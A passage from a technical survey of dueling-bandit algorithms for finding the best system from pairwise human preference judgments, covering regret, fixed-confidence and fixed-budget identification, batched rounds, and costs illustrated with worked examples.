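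This is partly due to the definition of regret. Weak regret counts only the gap between the winner and the better of the two systems compared, so the winner can meet any challenger without adding regret, and an algorithm has no reason to compare it with itself. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) cites Chen and Frazier's result that the expected weak regret of the Winner Stays algorithm is at most proportional to K², however long the run. The bound for a version designed for strong regret has an additional K log T term.

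Evaluators who work with people usually have to rule out identical pairs. Saxena and colleagues did so in their simulated studies with Double Thompson Sampling, because a real participant is unlikely to be asked to choose between two copies of the same option. The algorithm then picks the system with the highest draw among the others, so every comparison can yield information. But every comparison also adds some regret, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of comparisons and the logarithmic bound no longer applies. Losing that bound matters little to an evaluator who pays per judgment. The algorithm still lacks a rule for when to stop, or for how to divide a fixed budget among the pairs.

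## Stopping when sure, or stopping when the budget is spent

An evaluator who pays for each judgment can stop when the evidence for one system is strong enough or when the money runs out. Saad and colleagues designed a procedure for each case, FC-CWI for fixed confidence and FB-CWI for a fixed budget. Both look for a Condorcet winner, and FC-CWI runs FB-CWI with larger and larger budgets.

### Low regret slows down identification

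In both cases only the final choice matters. A common measure of its quality is **simple regret**, the average amount by which the chosen system falls short of the best one. RUCB and similar algorithms instead minimise cumulative regret, which adds up over the whole run.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) that these two aims conflict. The lower an algorithm's guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher the lowest simple regret it can reach. Their result is about ordinary bandits, which try one arm at a time and receive a score. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states it as an inequality:

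r_n ≥ exp(−C R_n)

Here R_n is the cumulative regret after n trials, r_n is the simple regret, and C is a positive constant. If R_n grows as a · ln n, the right-hand side equals n^(−Ca), so ten times as many trials reduce this bound only by a fixed factor. Like RUCB, an algorithm with low regret rarely tries the apparent losers, so it is unlikely to detect that one of them lost by chance.

Sampling everything equally often does much better in the long run. For two systems with a gap of 0.1, the chance of naming the wrong one as better is at most about 1 in 22,000 after 500 comparisons and 1 in 500 million after 1,000. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz therefore consider equal sampling a good benchmark when the number of trials is large. It is less attractive when there are many systems and the budget is modest, because 1,600 comparisons spread over the 120 pairs of 16 systems give each pair only about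 13.

### The price depends on gaps that nobody knows

The standard estimate of the number of comparisons needed under fixed confidence is

ln(1/d) × Σ 1/Δ_i²

where d is the permitted error probability, Δ_i is the gap between the Condorcet winner and system i, and the sum runs over all the losers. Saad and colleagues attribute a bound of this order to Maiti and colleagues, whose 2024 algorithm MidSearch assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better if the winner is also the strongest opponent of every loser, as it is under strong stochastic transitivity.

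Suppose a winner has four rivals and d is 0.05, so ln(1/d) is about 3.00. The following table shows each rival's share of the total in two cases that differ only in the last gap.

| Rival | Gap, first case | Comparisons | Gap, second case | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 75 | 0.20 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 300 | 0.10 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1,200 | 0.05 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 7,500 | 0.01 | 30,000 |
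| Total, up to a constant | | about 9,100 | | about 31,500 |

Changing one win rate from 52% to 51% more than triples the total number of comparisons. At Yan and colleagues' price of about 36 cents per comparison, the bill rises from roughly $3,300 to $11,300. Lowering d to 0.01 with the win rate still at 52% raises the total only to about 13,900 comparisons.

A pilot study doesn't solve the problem, because measuring the gap well enough to predict the required number of comparisons takes about as many as finding the winner. If the closest rival loses 52% of its first 1,000 comparisons with the winner, the usual 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. Those results are consistent with a gap of 0.05, which would take relatively few comparisons to confirm, and also with an exact tie.

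Even if the evaluator knew every gap, the number of comparisons would vary from run to run because the answers are random. Most theorems bound the average number. Saad and colleagues instead bound the number that a run stays below with probability 1 − d, which is closer to what a buyer needs in a quote. They show that when d is very small, this number can exceed the average by a factor as large as K, so an algorithm that needs few comparisons on average can still have a few extremely long runs.

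### A test that can run for ever

Wang and Ding use a simple stopping test for a single pair. After each answer, the test compares the observed win rate with one half and stops when the difference exceeds

√(ln(2n(n+1)/d) / (2n))

where n is the number of answers so far. The term n(n+1) allows for checking after every answer, and keeps the total chance of a false verdict below d however long the test runs.

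With d = 0.05, a pair with a gap of 0.1 typically needs about 860 comparisons. If the evaluator had known the gap and fixed the number in advance, 150 would have been enough. A pair with a gap of 0.01 needs about 137,000, which is 159 times as many, rather than the 100 times expected if the number grew only as 1/Δ². In the theory, this extra growth corresponds to a log(1/Δ) term. If the two systems are exactly tied, the test has at least a 95% chance of never stopping.

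Their algorithm TreeAscent finds the best of K systems with K − 1 such tests. With 16 systems, it starts with any one as champion and divides the others into blocks of one, two, four and eight. Each block holds a knockout tournament, and its winner then plays the champion. Every contest eliminates one system, so there are 15 contests instead of one for each of the 120 pairs. TreeAscent finds the Condorcet winner if that system wins every contest it plays, even if contests between other systems give wrong results.

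These other contests still have to finish, however, so the bound on TreeAscent's average number of comparisons depends on the smallest gap between any two systems, even if both are poor. A known minimum for the winner's gaps removes this problem. If the winner is known to beat every other system by at least 0.05, a contest still undecided after enough comparisons to reveal such a gap is very probably between two losers, and either may go through. With such a minimum, Wang and Ding can allow ties among the losers and remove the log(1/Δ) term.

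They also show that identifying the winner conflicts less with keeping weak regret low, because weak regret is zero whenever the true winner is one of the two systems compared. After TreeAscent has named a champion, their algorithm compares it with every other system in turn. Any systems that appear to beat the champion enter a new tournament with it, and the permitted error shrinks with every pass. The total weak regret therefore stays finite however long the run. For a fixed smallest gap, both the total weak regret and the number of comparisons needed to name the winner grow in proportion to K. An earlier method by Ma and colleagues achieved K log K for both and needed a total order.

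### Sequential Halving

A fixed-budget method starts from the number of comparisons and decides how to divide them. Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced one of the best-known, Sequential Halving, in 2013 for ordinary bandits. It runs in rounds, samples all remaining arms equally often in each round, and then drops the worse half. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives the number of samples per arm in a round as

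⌊T / (|S| · ⌈log₂ K⌉)⌋

where T is the budget and |S| is the number of arms left. Every round therefore costs about the same, and each arm's share doubles as the field halves.

An evaluator can apply the method to preferences by comparing each system with opponents drawn at random. Each answer then serves as a noisy score for that system, and the average of these scores estimates its Borda score. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses this conversion for the harder problem of assigning candidates to several positions at once.

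With 16 systems and 1,600 comparisons, the evaluator runs four rounds of 400. In the first round, the evaluator can split the systems into eight random pairs 50 times, comparing each pair once per split. Each comparison gives a result for both systems in the pair.

| Round | Systems left | Comparisons | Appearances per system | Average comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 400 | 50 | 3.3 |
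| 2 | 8 | 400 | 100 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 200 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The early rounds give imprecise estimates: a system with a true Borda score of 0.60 has about a 6% chance of winning fewer than half of its 50 comparisons in round 1. But most systems eliminated early are clearly poor, and the evaluator measures the last two most precisely. If the gap between the finalists is 0.05, the better one loses most of their 400 comparisons only about 2% of the time.

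All 400 comparisons in a round can go out to judges at once, because nothing changes until the round ends, but the evaluator has to know the budget beforehand. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a variant without this requirement, which repeats the shortest possible complete run until the money runs out and pools the results.

According to *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023), Sequential Halving is near-optimal when all arms are equally noisy. Close comparisons are roughly equally noisy, since the variance of a single answer is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.24 at 60%. The method is also still used as a component. For example, *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) includes a version that keeps the same allocation but uses a Bayesian posterior to choose which arms to keep.

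Not knowing the gaps can also increase the number of comparisons needed in the fixed-budget setting. For any fixed-budget algorithm, there are problems on which the error probability falls no faster than about exp(−T/(H ln K)), where T is the budget, K is the number of systems and H is the sum of 1/Δ_i². *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) recounts that researchers long assumed some algorithm could achieve about exp(−T/H), the rate one might expect if a fixed-confidence algorithm needs H · ln(1/d) comparisons, until Carpentier and Locatelli disproved it. With 16 systems, ln K is 2.8, so reaching the same error probability can take nearly three times as many comparisons as that rate would imply, ignoring constants.

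### When the pool shrinks, the scores change

A system's Borda score depends on its opponents, so each round of Sequential Halving measures a slightly different quantity as the pool shrinks. The guarantees for ordinary bandits do not carry over directly, because they rely on averages that stay fixed.

The effect can eliminate a Condorcet winner. In this invented example, W beats each of the others with probability 0.52, and Z is very poor.

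| | against W | against X | against Y | against Z | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| X | 0.48 | – | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Y | 0.48 | 0.49 | – | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Z | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.19 |

With accurate measurements, Sequential Halving drops W and Z in the first round and then selects X. W has only the third-highest Borda score because X and Y beat Z so heavily. Without Z, W would have the highest score among the remaining three. A larger budget doesn't help, because the measurements are already correct.

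Drawing opponents from the original pool in every round would keep the scores constant, and the method would look for the Borda winner, but it would keep spending comparisons on Z. An evaluator who wants the Condorcet winner needs a different score.

### How FB-CWI scores the systems

FB-CWI also eliminates systems in rounds, but it removes only the lowest-scoring eighth each time, rounded up. Starting from 16 systems, 14, 12, 10 and 8 remain after the first four rounds, and then one leaves per round, for 11 rounds in all. In each round, FB-CWI divides an equal allowance of comparisons among the remaining systems and splits each system's share into three parts:

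1. A quarter goes on searching for a strong opponent, one that beats the system as clearly as possible. The search covers all K systems, including those already eliminated.
2. Another quarter goes on fresh comparisons with the opponent found, to measure the gap.
3. The remaining half goes on a **quantile score**. FB-CWI compares the system with the others still in the pool and estimates a gap that lies between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of its gaps against them.

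The system's total is the quantile score plus the gap from the second part, with any positive gap counted as zero.

Both parts separate a Condorcet winner from the rest, but in different situations. No system beats the winner, so the search finds no strong opponent and its result is close to zero. For a loser that is nearly level with the winner, the search may find a third system that beats it by a wide margin. The quantile score helps when the winner is almost tied with one or two rivals but well ahead of the others, since it ignores the closest contests when the pool is large. This score is positive for the winner and zero or negative for at least a quarter of the systems, because one system's win is another's loss. FB-CWI removes only an eighth of the systems, so it keeps the winner unless the measurements are badly wrong.

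In the four-system example, with accurate measurements, W scores 0.02, X and Y score −0.04 each, and Z scores −0.90. FB-CWI removes Z first, then X or Y, and finally selects W. It would need thousands of comparisons per pair to detect differences this small.

Saad and colleagues run the search with Bracketed Sequential Halving, a variant of Sequential Halving from *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022). It starts with a small random group of candidates and opens larger groups as the budget allows. When many opponents would suffice, a small group probably contains one, so the search need not sample all K.

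The splitting means that the procedure needs a lot of data. With 16 systems and T = 20,000, each system gets 60 comparisons in the first round, of which 15 go to the search, 15 to measuring the gap and 30 to the quantile score. Those 30 amount to two comparisons with each of the other 15 systems. The minimum budget is 8K · log_{8/7} K, or about 2,660 comparisons for 16 systems, which is more than the 1,600 in the Sequential Halving example. Below this minimum, the procedure returns an arbitrary system.

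### How FC-CWI decides that it can stop

FC-CWI runs FB-CWI with a budget T and then checks whether the result is certain enough. If not, it doubles T and starts again with new comparisons. It can stop when it has either of two kinds of certificate.

The **direct certificate** compares the named system with each of the others, using up to T further comparisons, and requires it to be clearly ahead of them all. This is slow if another system is nearly level with it. The **elimination certificate** requires the systems removed in every round to have scores clearly below zero. If all the others are losers, the remaining system must be the winner, even if its lead over some of them is too small to measure. This certificate uses the comparisons FB-CWI has already made.

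With 16 systems, the first budget large enough to run is about 2,840, followed by 5,680, 11,360 and 22,700. Each attempt can use up to 2T, so if the certificate comes only in the last attempt, the total may reach 85,000. About half of this goes on that attempt. Doubling therefore wastes at most a constant factor, but the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which attempt will be the last.

Saad and colleagues prove that FC-CWI returns the wrong system with probability at most d if a Condorcet winner exists. Without one, every system loses to some other, so the elimination certificate could correctly reject all but one system even though the remaining one also loses to another. If two systems tie for first place and beat all the others, any algorithm with this error guarantee has an infinite average running time.

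### What the bounds establish

Up to logarithmic factors, the upper bound on the number of comparisons FC-CWI needs is the smaller of two quantities. The first is the sum over the winner's gaps from the earlier example. The second is the number of comparisons needed to find a strong enough opponent for every loser and then confirm each defeat.

Suppose there are 100 systems and one of them loses to ten others by at least 0.3. Finding one of those ten takes on the order of 100/(10 × 0.3²), or about 110 comparisons, and confirming the defeat with d = 0.05 takes about 33 more. If the gap between this system and the winner is 0.02, eliminating it by comparing it with the winner would take about 7,500 comparisons. If only one opponent beat it by at least 0.3, finding that opponent would take ten times as many comparisons as finding one of ten. Saad and colleagues prove that the comparisons spent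 on this search are unavoidable by taking any matrix without ties and rearranging each loser's defeats among its opponents so that the search is as hard as the upper bound suggests.

For FB-CWI with a fixed budget T, the probability of naming the wrong system falls exponentially with T. In one bound, the exponent is T/(H log K log T) up to an unspecified constant factor, where H is again the sum of 1/Δ_i² for the winner. A second bound replaces H with terms for the comparisons needed to search for the winner and confirm it, and applies once T is large enough to cover most of the search.

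By the corresponding lower bound, for any list of winner's gaps and any fixed-budget algorithm, some matrix with those gaps gives an error probability of at least ¼ exp(−22T/H). The exponential form is therefore right, apart from constants and logarithms. Another result is that when half of the systems each have s clear defeats with a gap of Δ and are nearly level otherwise, any algorithm needs on the order of K²/(sΔ²) comparisons to be right with a reasonable probability.

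These lower bounds hold for the worst matrix in a class, not for each matrix. An algorithm that always names system 3 makes no errors when system 3 is the best, so a useful bound has to consider several matrices at once. Under fixed confidence, an algorithm must reach the required confidence on every matrix, which rules out always naming the same system and makes it possible to prove bounds for individual matrices. Saad and colleagues conjecture that such bounds are much harder to prove for a fixed budget, and perhaps impossible.

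An evaluator can't calculate a price or an error rate from these formulas. With 16 systems and T = 20,000, the factor in front of the exponential in FB-CWI's first bound is about 12,000, so the bound is uninformative until the exponential falls below about 1/12,000. The exponent also depends on gaps that the evaluator doesn't know.

### Two million comparisons

Saad and colleagues tested FC-CWI on simulated preference matrices against MidSearch and Explore–Verify, a 2016 algorithm by Karnin that looks for each loser's best opponent and then verifies the defeats. In most of the matrices, a Condorcet winner beats every other system by at least a set margin, and among the losers, a fraction of the pairs have a large gap and the other pairs are tied.

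With 128 systems, a minimum margin of 0.05, gaps of 0.3 between some of the losers, and d = 0.1, the median numbers of comparisons were:

| Algorithm | Median comparisons | Errors in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| FC-CWI | 1.95 million | 0 |
| Explore–Verify | 4.00 million | 0 |
| MidSearch | 8.42 million | 0 |

Explore–Verify was competitive on 64 systems when the gaps between losers were large, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster than FC-CWI's as the number of systems rose from 100 to 900. FC-CWI also did well without large gaps between losers. On 200 systems that followed a Bradley-Terry model, it needed about 840,000 comparisons at one level of difficulty, while MidSearch needed 5.3 million. MidSearch once reached the cap of 7 million without finishing.

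These totals show that the constant omitted from an "up to a constant" bound can be large. For the 128 systems, the formula ln(1/d) × Σ 1/Δ_i² gives at most 117,000 judgments, but the best algorithm used 1.95 million, about 17 times as many. At 36 cents each, those would cost about $700,000.

The proof of the guarantee requires a constant of at least 2 in the elimination certificate, but the experiments used 0.5, which Saad and colleagues chose by trying several values on the 128-system problem. No errors occurred at that setting, which is encouraging, but ten runs are too few to confirm an error rate below 10%. The experiments measured only how long fixed-confidence algorithms run, so they do not show how often FB-CWI is right when it must stop at a given budget.

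### What a fixed budget gives up

A fixed-budget method always finishes within its budget and returns a system, but it does not certify that this system is the best. This is because its bounds on the error probability depend on the gaps between systems, which are still unknown when the method stops.

The evaluator can still use the data to test whether the winner is better than the other finalist. Suppose the winner of the Sequential Halving example takes the final by 208 comparisons to 192. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would lead by at least this much almost half the time, so the result is very weak evidence of a difference. A result of 240 to 160 would be convincing. This test is valid because the last 400 comparisons were not used to choose the finalists. However, it does not cover the 14 systems eliminated earlier on much weaker evidence.

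FB-CWI allows a compromise. In the form that FC-CWI uses, a single run makes at most 2T comparisons and returns a system and a yes-or-no certificate. An evaluator can stay within budget by setting T to half the available comparisons, then report both results. A "yes" has the same guarantee as in FC-CWI. But if two systems are close, the answer may well be "no", and the run may have used half the budget trying to certify the winner instead of finding it.

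The reverse approach is to run a fixed-confidence algorithm and stop it when the money runs out. If the algorithm has not yet certified a winner, the evaluator again has only a current leader. The algorithm may also have allocated its comparisons poorly for the available budget, because its allocation was meant for a longer run.

### Choosing the best few with a small budget

A wrong choice matters less when the gap between the chosen system and the winner is small. In the second case of the example with four rivals, about 95% of the comparisons go toward separating the winner from a system that people prefer to it 49% of the time. An evaluator may not mind naming that system instead.

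In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) aim to choose the k best of a large set of candidates, such as language models or job applicants, with a limited number of human evaluations. They minimise the expected loss in quality from the candidates chosen, rather than maximise the chance of choosing exactly the right k, so confusing two near-equals adds little to the loss. They observe that fixed-confidence dueling-bandit methods for this task tend to need far more evaluations than the budgets they consider.

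Their method uses two kinds of evaluation, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of one candidate and a comparison of two. Ratings show roughly how good a candidate is and may cost less than comparisons. They are useful early on, when a random pair is likely to consist of two candidates with no chance of selection. Comparisons are better for ordering the few candidates that remain close to the cut-off. The model allows the two kinds to differ in price and accuracy.

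Each candidate has a single hidden quality in this model, so an answer about two candidates can change the estimates for others. Suppose judges have preferred A to B and C to D, and now prefer B to C. The new answer raises the estimate for B, and therefore for A, which beat B. It lowers the estimates for C and D. In a model with a separate probability for every pair, this answer would change only the estimate for B against C, but the model would remain valid if preferences formed a cycle.

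Goldberger and Rudi find it too short-sighted to choose the next evaluation by how much it would improve the selection if the process ended immediately afterwards. This rule gives no value to any evaluation that cannot change the current top k by itself. If a candidate is several answers away from the cut-off, the first of those answers appears worthless.

They therefore set a quality threshold that k candidates are expected to exceed. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty, they compute how far each candidate in the current top k is likely to fall below the threshold, and how far each of the other candidates is likely to rise above it. They then choose the evaluation that most reduces the sum of these expected errors per unit of cost. Near the end of the budget, when there are few later choices to prepare for, the method switches to the short-sighted rule.

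When the two kinds of evaluation are mixed, a rule that simply rewards certainty leads to buying too many ratings, a mistake Goldberger and Rudi say they made at first. Ratings also reveal how good the candidates are on average, which makes the estimate for each candidate more certain but doesn't help order them. Goldberger and Rudi's threshold moves with the average, so the rule no longer rewards this extra certainty.

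The main rule is proven to find the right selection as the number of evaluations grows without limit, and in simulations the method beat the few existing alternatives. In its basic form, the method waits for each answer before choosing the next evaluation. Assigning tasks to people one at a time is cumbersome, so another version chooses a whole batch of evaluations in each round.

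## Batched dueling bandits: comparisons in a few parallel rounds

Sequential Halving can send out a whole round of comparisons at once. In *Batched Dueling Bandits*, Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) adapted the regret-minimising algorithms of web search to make comparisons in rounds.

In this version of the problem, the algorithm may use at most B batches. The operator has to supply both B and T, the total number of comparisons. If B equals T, each batch contains one comparison and the problem is sequential again.

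### PCOMP

The simplest of their algorithms, PCOMP, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. It starts with all K systems and repeats three steps in each round r:

1. Compare every pair of surviving systems c_r times, where c_r is T^(r/B), rounded down.
2. Calculate each pair's win rate from this round's answers alone.
3. Drop any system that another survivor has beaten with a win rate above ½ + γ_r.

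The confidence radius γ_r comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

γ_r = √(ln(1/δ) / (2c_r)), with δ = 1/(6TK²B)

Each round gives a pair T^(1/B) times as many comparisons as the round before. The short early rounds remove very poor systems with few comparisons, and only close rivals reach the longer rounds. With this δ, the probability that any estimated win rate in the whole run differs from its true value by more than its radius is at most 1/T. If every estimate is within its radius, the Condorcet winner is never eliminated, because no other system truly beats it.

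### Ten systems in four rounds

Suppose K = 10, T = 10,000 and B = 4. Then T^(1/B) is 10, ln(1/δ) is about 17.0, and the ten systems form 45 pairs.

| Round | Comparisons per pair | Total with all ten systems | Radius | Win rate needed to drop an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 450 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 100 | 4,500 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 45,000 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Round 1 can't remove any system, because even a win rate of 1.00, from ten wins out of ten, isn't high enough. In round 2, a system needs at least 80 wins out of 100 to remove its opponent. A system that people prefer 70% of the time wins that many in only about 2% of cases.

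After two rounds, PCOMP has used 4,950 comparisons and has 5,050 left. Round 3 needs 1,000 comparisons per pair, so the remaining budget covers at most five pairs. Three systems form three pairs and four form six, so round 3 fits only if round 2 has removed at least seven of the ten systems. This is likely only if seven systems each lose to some other system at least 80% of the time.

PCOMP's pseudocode checks the total only before a round starts. With all ten systems left, it would begin round 3 and run far past T. An evaluator who cut the round short to stay within 10,000 could make 112 comparisons per pair, which gives a radius of 0.28, hardly better than in round 2. Each pair would then have had 222 comparisons over the three rounds, the same number as in a single batch of 10,000 spread over the 45 pairs, so adapting would have gained nothing.

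### What fewer rounds cost

If a Condorcet winner exists, PCOMP's expected regret is at most

3K · T^(1/B) · ln(6TK²B) · Σ 1/Δ_j

where Δ_j is the gap between the winner and system j, and the sum runs over the losers.

The factor T^(1/B) comes from using few rounds. If the win rates are within their radii, a system can survive a round against the winner only if its gap is at most 2γ_r, which means that the round had at most 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ_j² comparisons per pair. In the example, this limit is about 380 for a gap of 0.30, so such a system may survive round 2, which has 100 comparisons per pair, and then be compared another 1,000 times per pair in round 3. A sequential algorithm could have dropped it as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Each round is longer than the last by a factor of T^(1/B), so the overshoot is at most about that factor.

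For T = 100,000, the factor falls quickly as the number of rounds grows:

| Rounds B | T^(1/B) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 316 |
| 4 | 17.8 |
| 8 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 (sequential) | 1.0 |

With log₂ T rounds, the factor is exactly 2 and each round is twice as long as the previous one. A fully sequential algorithm can at best halve this factor, so about log T rounds are nearly as good as full adaptivity. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues had already proved the same for ordinary bandits, using a similar elimination scheme, in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2020), and PCOMP's analysis follows theirs.

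Their result depends on the probabilities staying fixed. For ordinary bandits whose rewards may change arbitrarily, Esfandiari and colleagues proved that regret is at least proportional to T/B. In that setting, sixteen batches would lead to far more regret than a sequential run.

The bound describes how regret grows, but it can't be used to predict regret in a small study. In the ten-system example, with a gap of 0.20 for all nine losers, the bound is about 229,000, but 10,000 comparisons can add at most 2,000 to the regret.

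### No algorithm can avoid the factor

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm with at most B batches, there is a preference matrix on which its expected regret is at least proportional to

K · T^(1/B) / (B² · Δ_min)

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between the winner and another system. This holds even if the matrix satisfies strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, and even if the algorithm chooses the size of each batch from earlier answers.

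An example with T = 10,000 and B = 4 illustrates the argument. There are four checkpoints, at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. If each of the first three batches ends before its corresponding checkpoint, the last batch has to run from below 1,000 to 10,000. Whatever batch sizes the algorithm chooses, some batch starts before one checkpoint and runs at least to the next. The algorithm has to choose all of that batch's comparisons using at most a tenth of the data it will have when the batch ends. For some gap, this is too little data to reveal the winner, so the batch keeps comparing poor systems. The algorithm can't prepare for that gap because the actual gap is unknown in advance.

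An algorithm with fewer than about log T / log log T rounds therefore cannot keep regret to a power of log T. Weaker regret guarantees need fewer rounds. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* that about log log T batches are enough for an ordinary bandit algorithm to keep regret near √(KT), roughly the best guarantee that holds whatever the gaps are. They prove that that many batches are no longer enough if the algorithm can store very little information between batches.

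### Seed sets: SCOMP and SCOMP2

If many systems survive for a long time, PCOMP keeps comparing every pair of them, and its worst-case regret grows with K². SCOMP avoids most of these comparisons by testing systems against a small random **seed set**, which includes each system with probability 1/√K. With 100 systems, the seed set has about ten members. Comparing them with each other and with the remaining 90 takes 945 pairs instead of 4,950.

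A seed system eliminates any system it beats by more than 3γ_r. The seed set may not include the best system, so SCOMP stops using the seed set if some system beats every seed by more than 3γ_r. It then keeps only the systems that beat every seed by more than γ_r and runs PCOMP on them. On average, at most √K systems are better than the best seed, so PCOMP compares about ten systems instead of 100.

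Under strong stochastic transitivity, the best system is every seed's strongest opponent, so it is still a candidate at the switch. The triangle inequality limits the regret before the switch, because if the best system and a surviving rival are both close to the best seed, they can't be far from each other.

Without transitivity, the switch can remove the winner. In the first three-system example, A beats both B and C with probability 0.52, and B beats C with probability 0.90. Suppose the seed set contains only C. B will soon beat C by enough to trigger the switch, but A's lead over C is much too small to pass the test, so SCOMP discards A, the Condorcet winner.

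SCOMP2 splits each round in two. It first compares the seeds with each other and picks one that no other seed has clearly beaten. It then compares only that candidate with the surviving systems. With 100 systems and ten seeds, it compares 45 pairs and then 99, instead of 945. The choice of candidate may be slightly wrong, so SCOMP2 requires a lead of 5γ_r before it eliminates a system or switches to PCOMP.

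For a fixed smallest gap, the bounds compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Assumption | Maximum rounds | Regret grows at most as |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCOMP | Condorcet winner | B | K² · T^(1/B) · log T |
| SCOMP | strong stochastic transitivity, triangle inequality | B + 1 | K^1.5 · T^(1/B) · log T |
| SCOMP2 | strong stochastic transitivity, triangle inequality | 2B + 1 | K · B · T^(1/B) · log T |

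A fourth algorithm, R-SCOMP, draws a new seed set after each switch instead of going straight to PCOMP. SCOMP's regret bound in terms of each system's own gap contains a factor of √K, which is 10 for 100 systems. R-SCOMP lowers this factor to K^0.17, or about 2.2, with ten extra rounds.

### Sixteen rounds against 100,000 updates

Agarwal and colleagues compared their algorithms with three sequential ones, RUCB, RMED1 and Beat the Mean, in simulations with T = 100,000 and B = 16. Two of the preference matrices came from real data, one on the six arXiv rankers and the other on people's preferences among the 16 most popular types of sushi in a survey. The other two were synthetic, with 100 systems each. One followed a Bradley-Terry model. In the other, one system beat all the others by the same gap and the others were tied with each other, as in the proof of the lower bound.

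Averaged over ten runs, SCOMP2's regret was comparable to RMED1's on all four matrices and lower than RUCB's on three. PCOMP and SCOMP did much better than Beat the Mean on the ranker and sushi matrices, but they did worse on the matrices with 100 systems, consistent with their dependence on K. SCOMP2's regret fell as B rose from 2 to 8 to 16, and on the Bradley-Terry matrix it came very close to RMED1's.

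These results support the theory, with two qualifications. SCOMP2 may use up to 2B + 1 rounds, so B = 16 allows as many as 33. The experiments also used an elimination rule based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, like RMED's, instead of the radius γ_r, because it worked much better in practice.

### C2B: comparing everyone with the likely winner

The best sequential algorithms don't assume that preferences are transitive, and their regret grows as K log T over long runs. PCOMP can't match this with any number of rounds because of its K² factor. RUCB and RMED aren't easy to run in batches either, since both keep changing a system's opponent as answers arrive.

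*An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) nearly closed this gap with an algorithm called C2B. Before each round, C2B pools the answers from all rounds so far and counts how many survivors each system has clearly beaten. The system with the highest count becomes the candidate. In the next round, C2B compares each system that the candidate has clearly beaten only with the candidate, and every other system with all the survivors.

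The last rule lets the true winner catch up when another system has more clear wins. Suppose five systems rank from 1 (best) to 5. System 2 has clearly beaten 3, 4 and 5, so it is the candidate, while system 1 has clearly beaten only system 2. If system 1 were compared only with system 2, its count of clear wins would stay at one and system 2 would remain the candidate. Because system 2 hasn't beaten it, system 1 is compared with all the others and can build up the wins it needs.

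Once the Condorcet winner has clearly beaten all the others, each round compares it only with each remaining system. With 30 systems, that is at most 29 pairs instead of 435. With about log T rounds and fixed gaps, C2B's regret grows at most as K² log² K + K log T. Only the second term depends on T, so it dominates in a long run, and it matches the best order of growth for sequential algorithms.

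Agarwal and colleagues tested C2B on six matrices: the arXiv rankers, the sushi data, two sets of candidates in Irish elections, and 30 rankers each from a Microsoft and a Yahoo search dataset. With log T rounds, C2B always had lower regret than Beat the Mean and was comparable to RUCB on every matrix except Yahoo's. With six more rounds, it had lower regret than RUCB on all six matrices and was comparable to RMED on all but Yahoo's. C2B also beat SCOMP2 on most of the matrices. SCOMP2's results varied from run to run, probably because it draws its seed set at random.

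### The goal is still low regret

These algorithms relax the requirement for sequential feedback, but they are still designed for low regret over a known T. If only one system is left in C2B, the algorithm compares it with itself for the rest of the run. Similarly, when the next round would exceed T, Esfandiari and colleagues' algorithm uses all the remaining trials on the arm with the best average so far. In the ten-system example, the equivalent would be to compare whichever system is ahead after round 2 with itself 5,050 times, which would waste half of the judgments for someone paying for them.

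Like Interleaved Filter, PCOMP can reach T with several systems left, and it has no rule for choosing between them. Sequential Halving would also take four rounds for ten systems and 10,000 comparisons, but it would use 2,500 of them to compare the last two systems and would always select one of them.

Earlier work studied limited rounds without considering regret. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) considers how to find the k most biased of n coins when an algorithm can choose which coins to toss in only a few rounds. Ranking fits this model if each coin's bias is a system's Borda score. According to the discussion of this work in the conference version of the C2B paper (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan), a constant number of rounds is enough to find the best system or the best few with the optimal number of comparisons under strong stochastic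 transitivity.

### Choosing informative pairs for a crowd

Image and video quality researchers developed batched comparisons independently of the bandit literature. The systems they rank are versions of a picture or clip with different distortions, and they want to place all of them on a quality scale, not just find the best. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model or Thurstone's, which is similar.

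*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, by Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), introduced Crowd-BT, which estimates each judge's reliability along with the scores, so that careless judges count for less. Although Crowd-BT was designed for crowdsourcing, it works sequentially, choosing the most informative pair after each answer.

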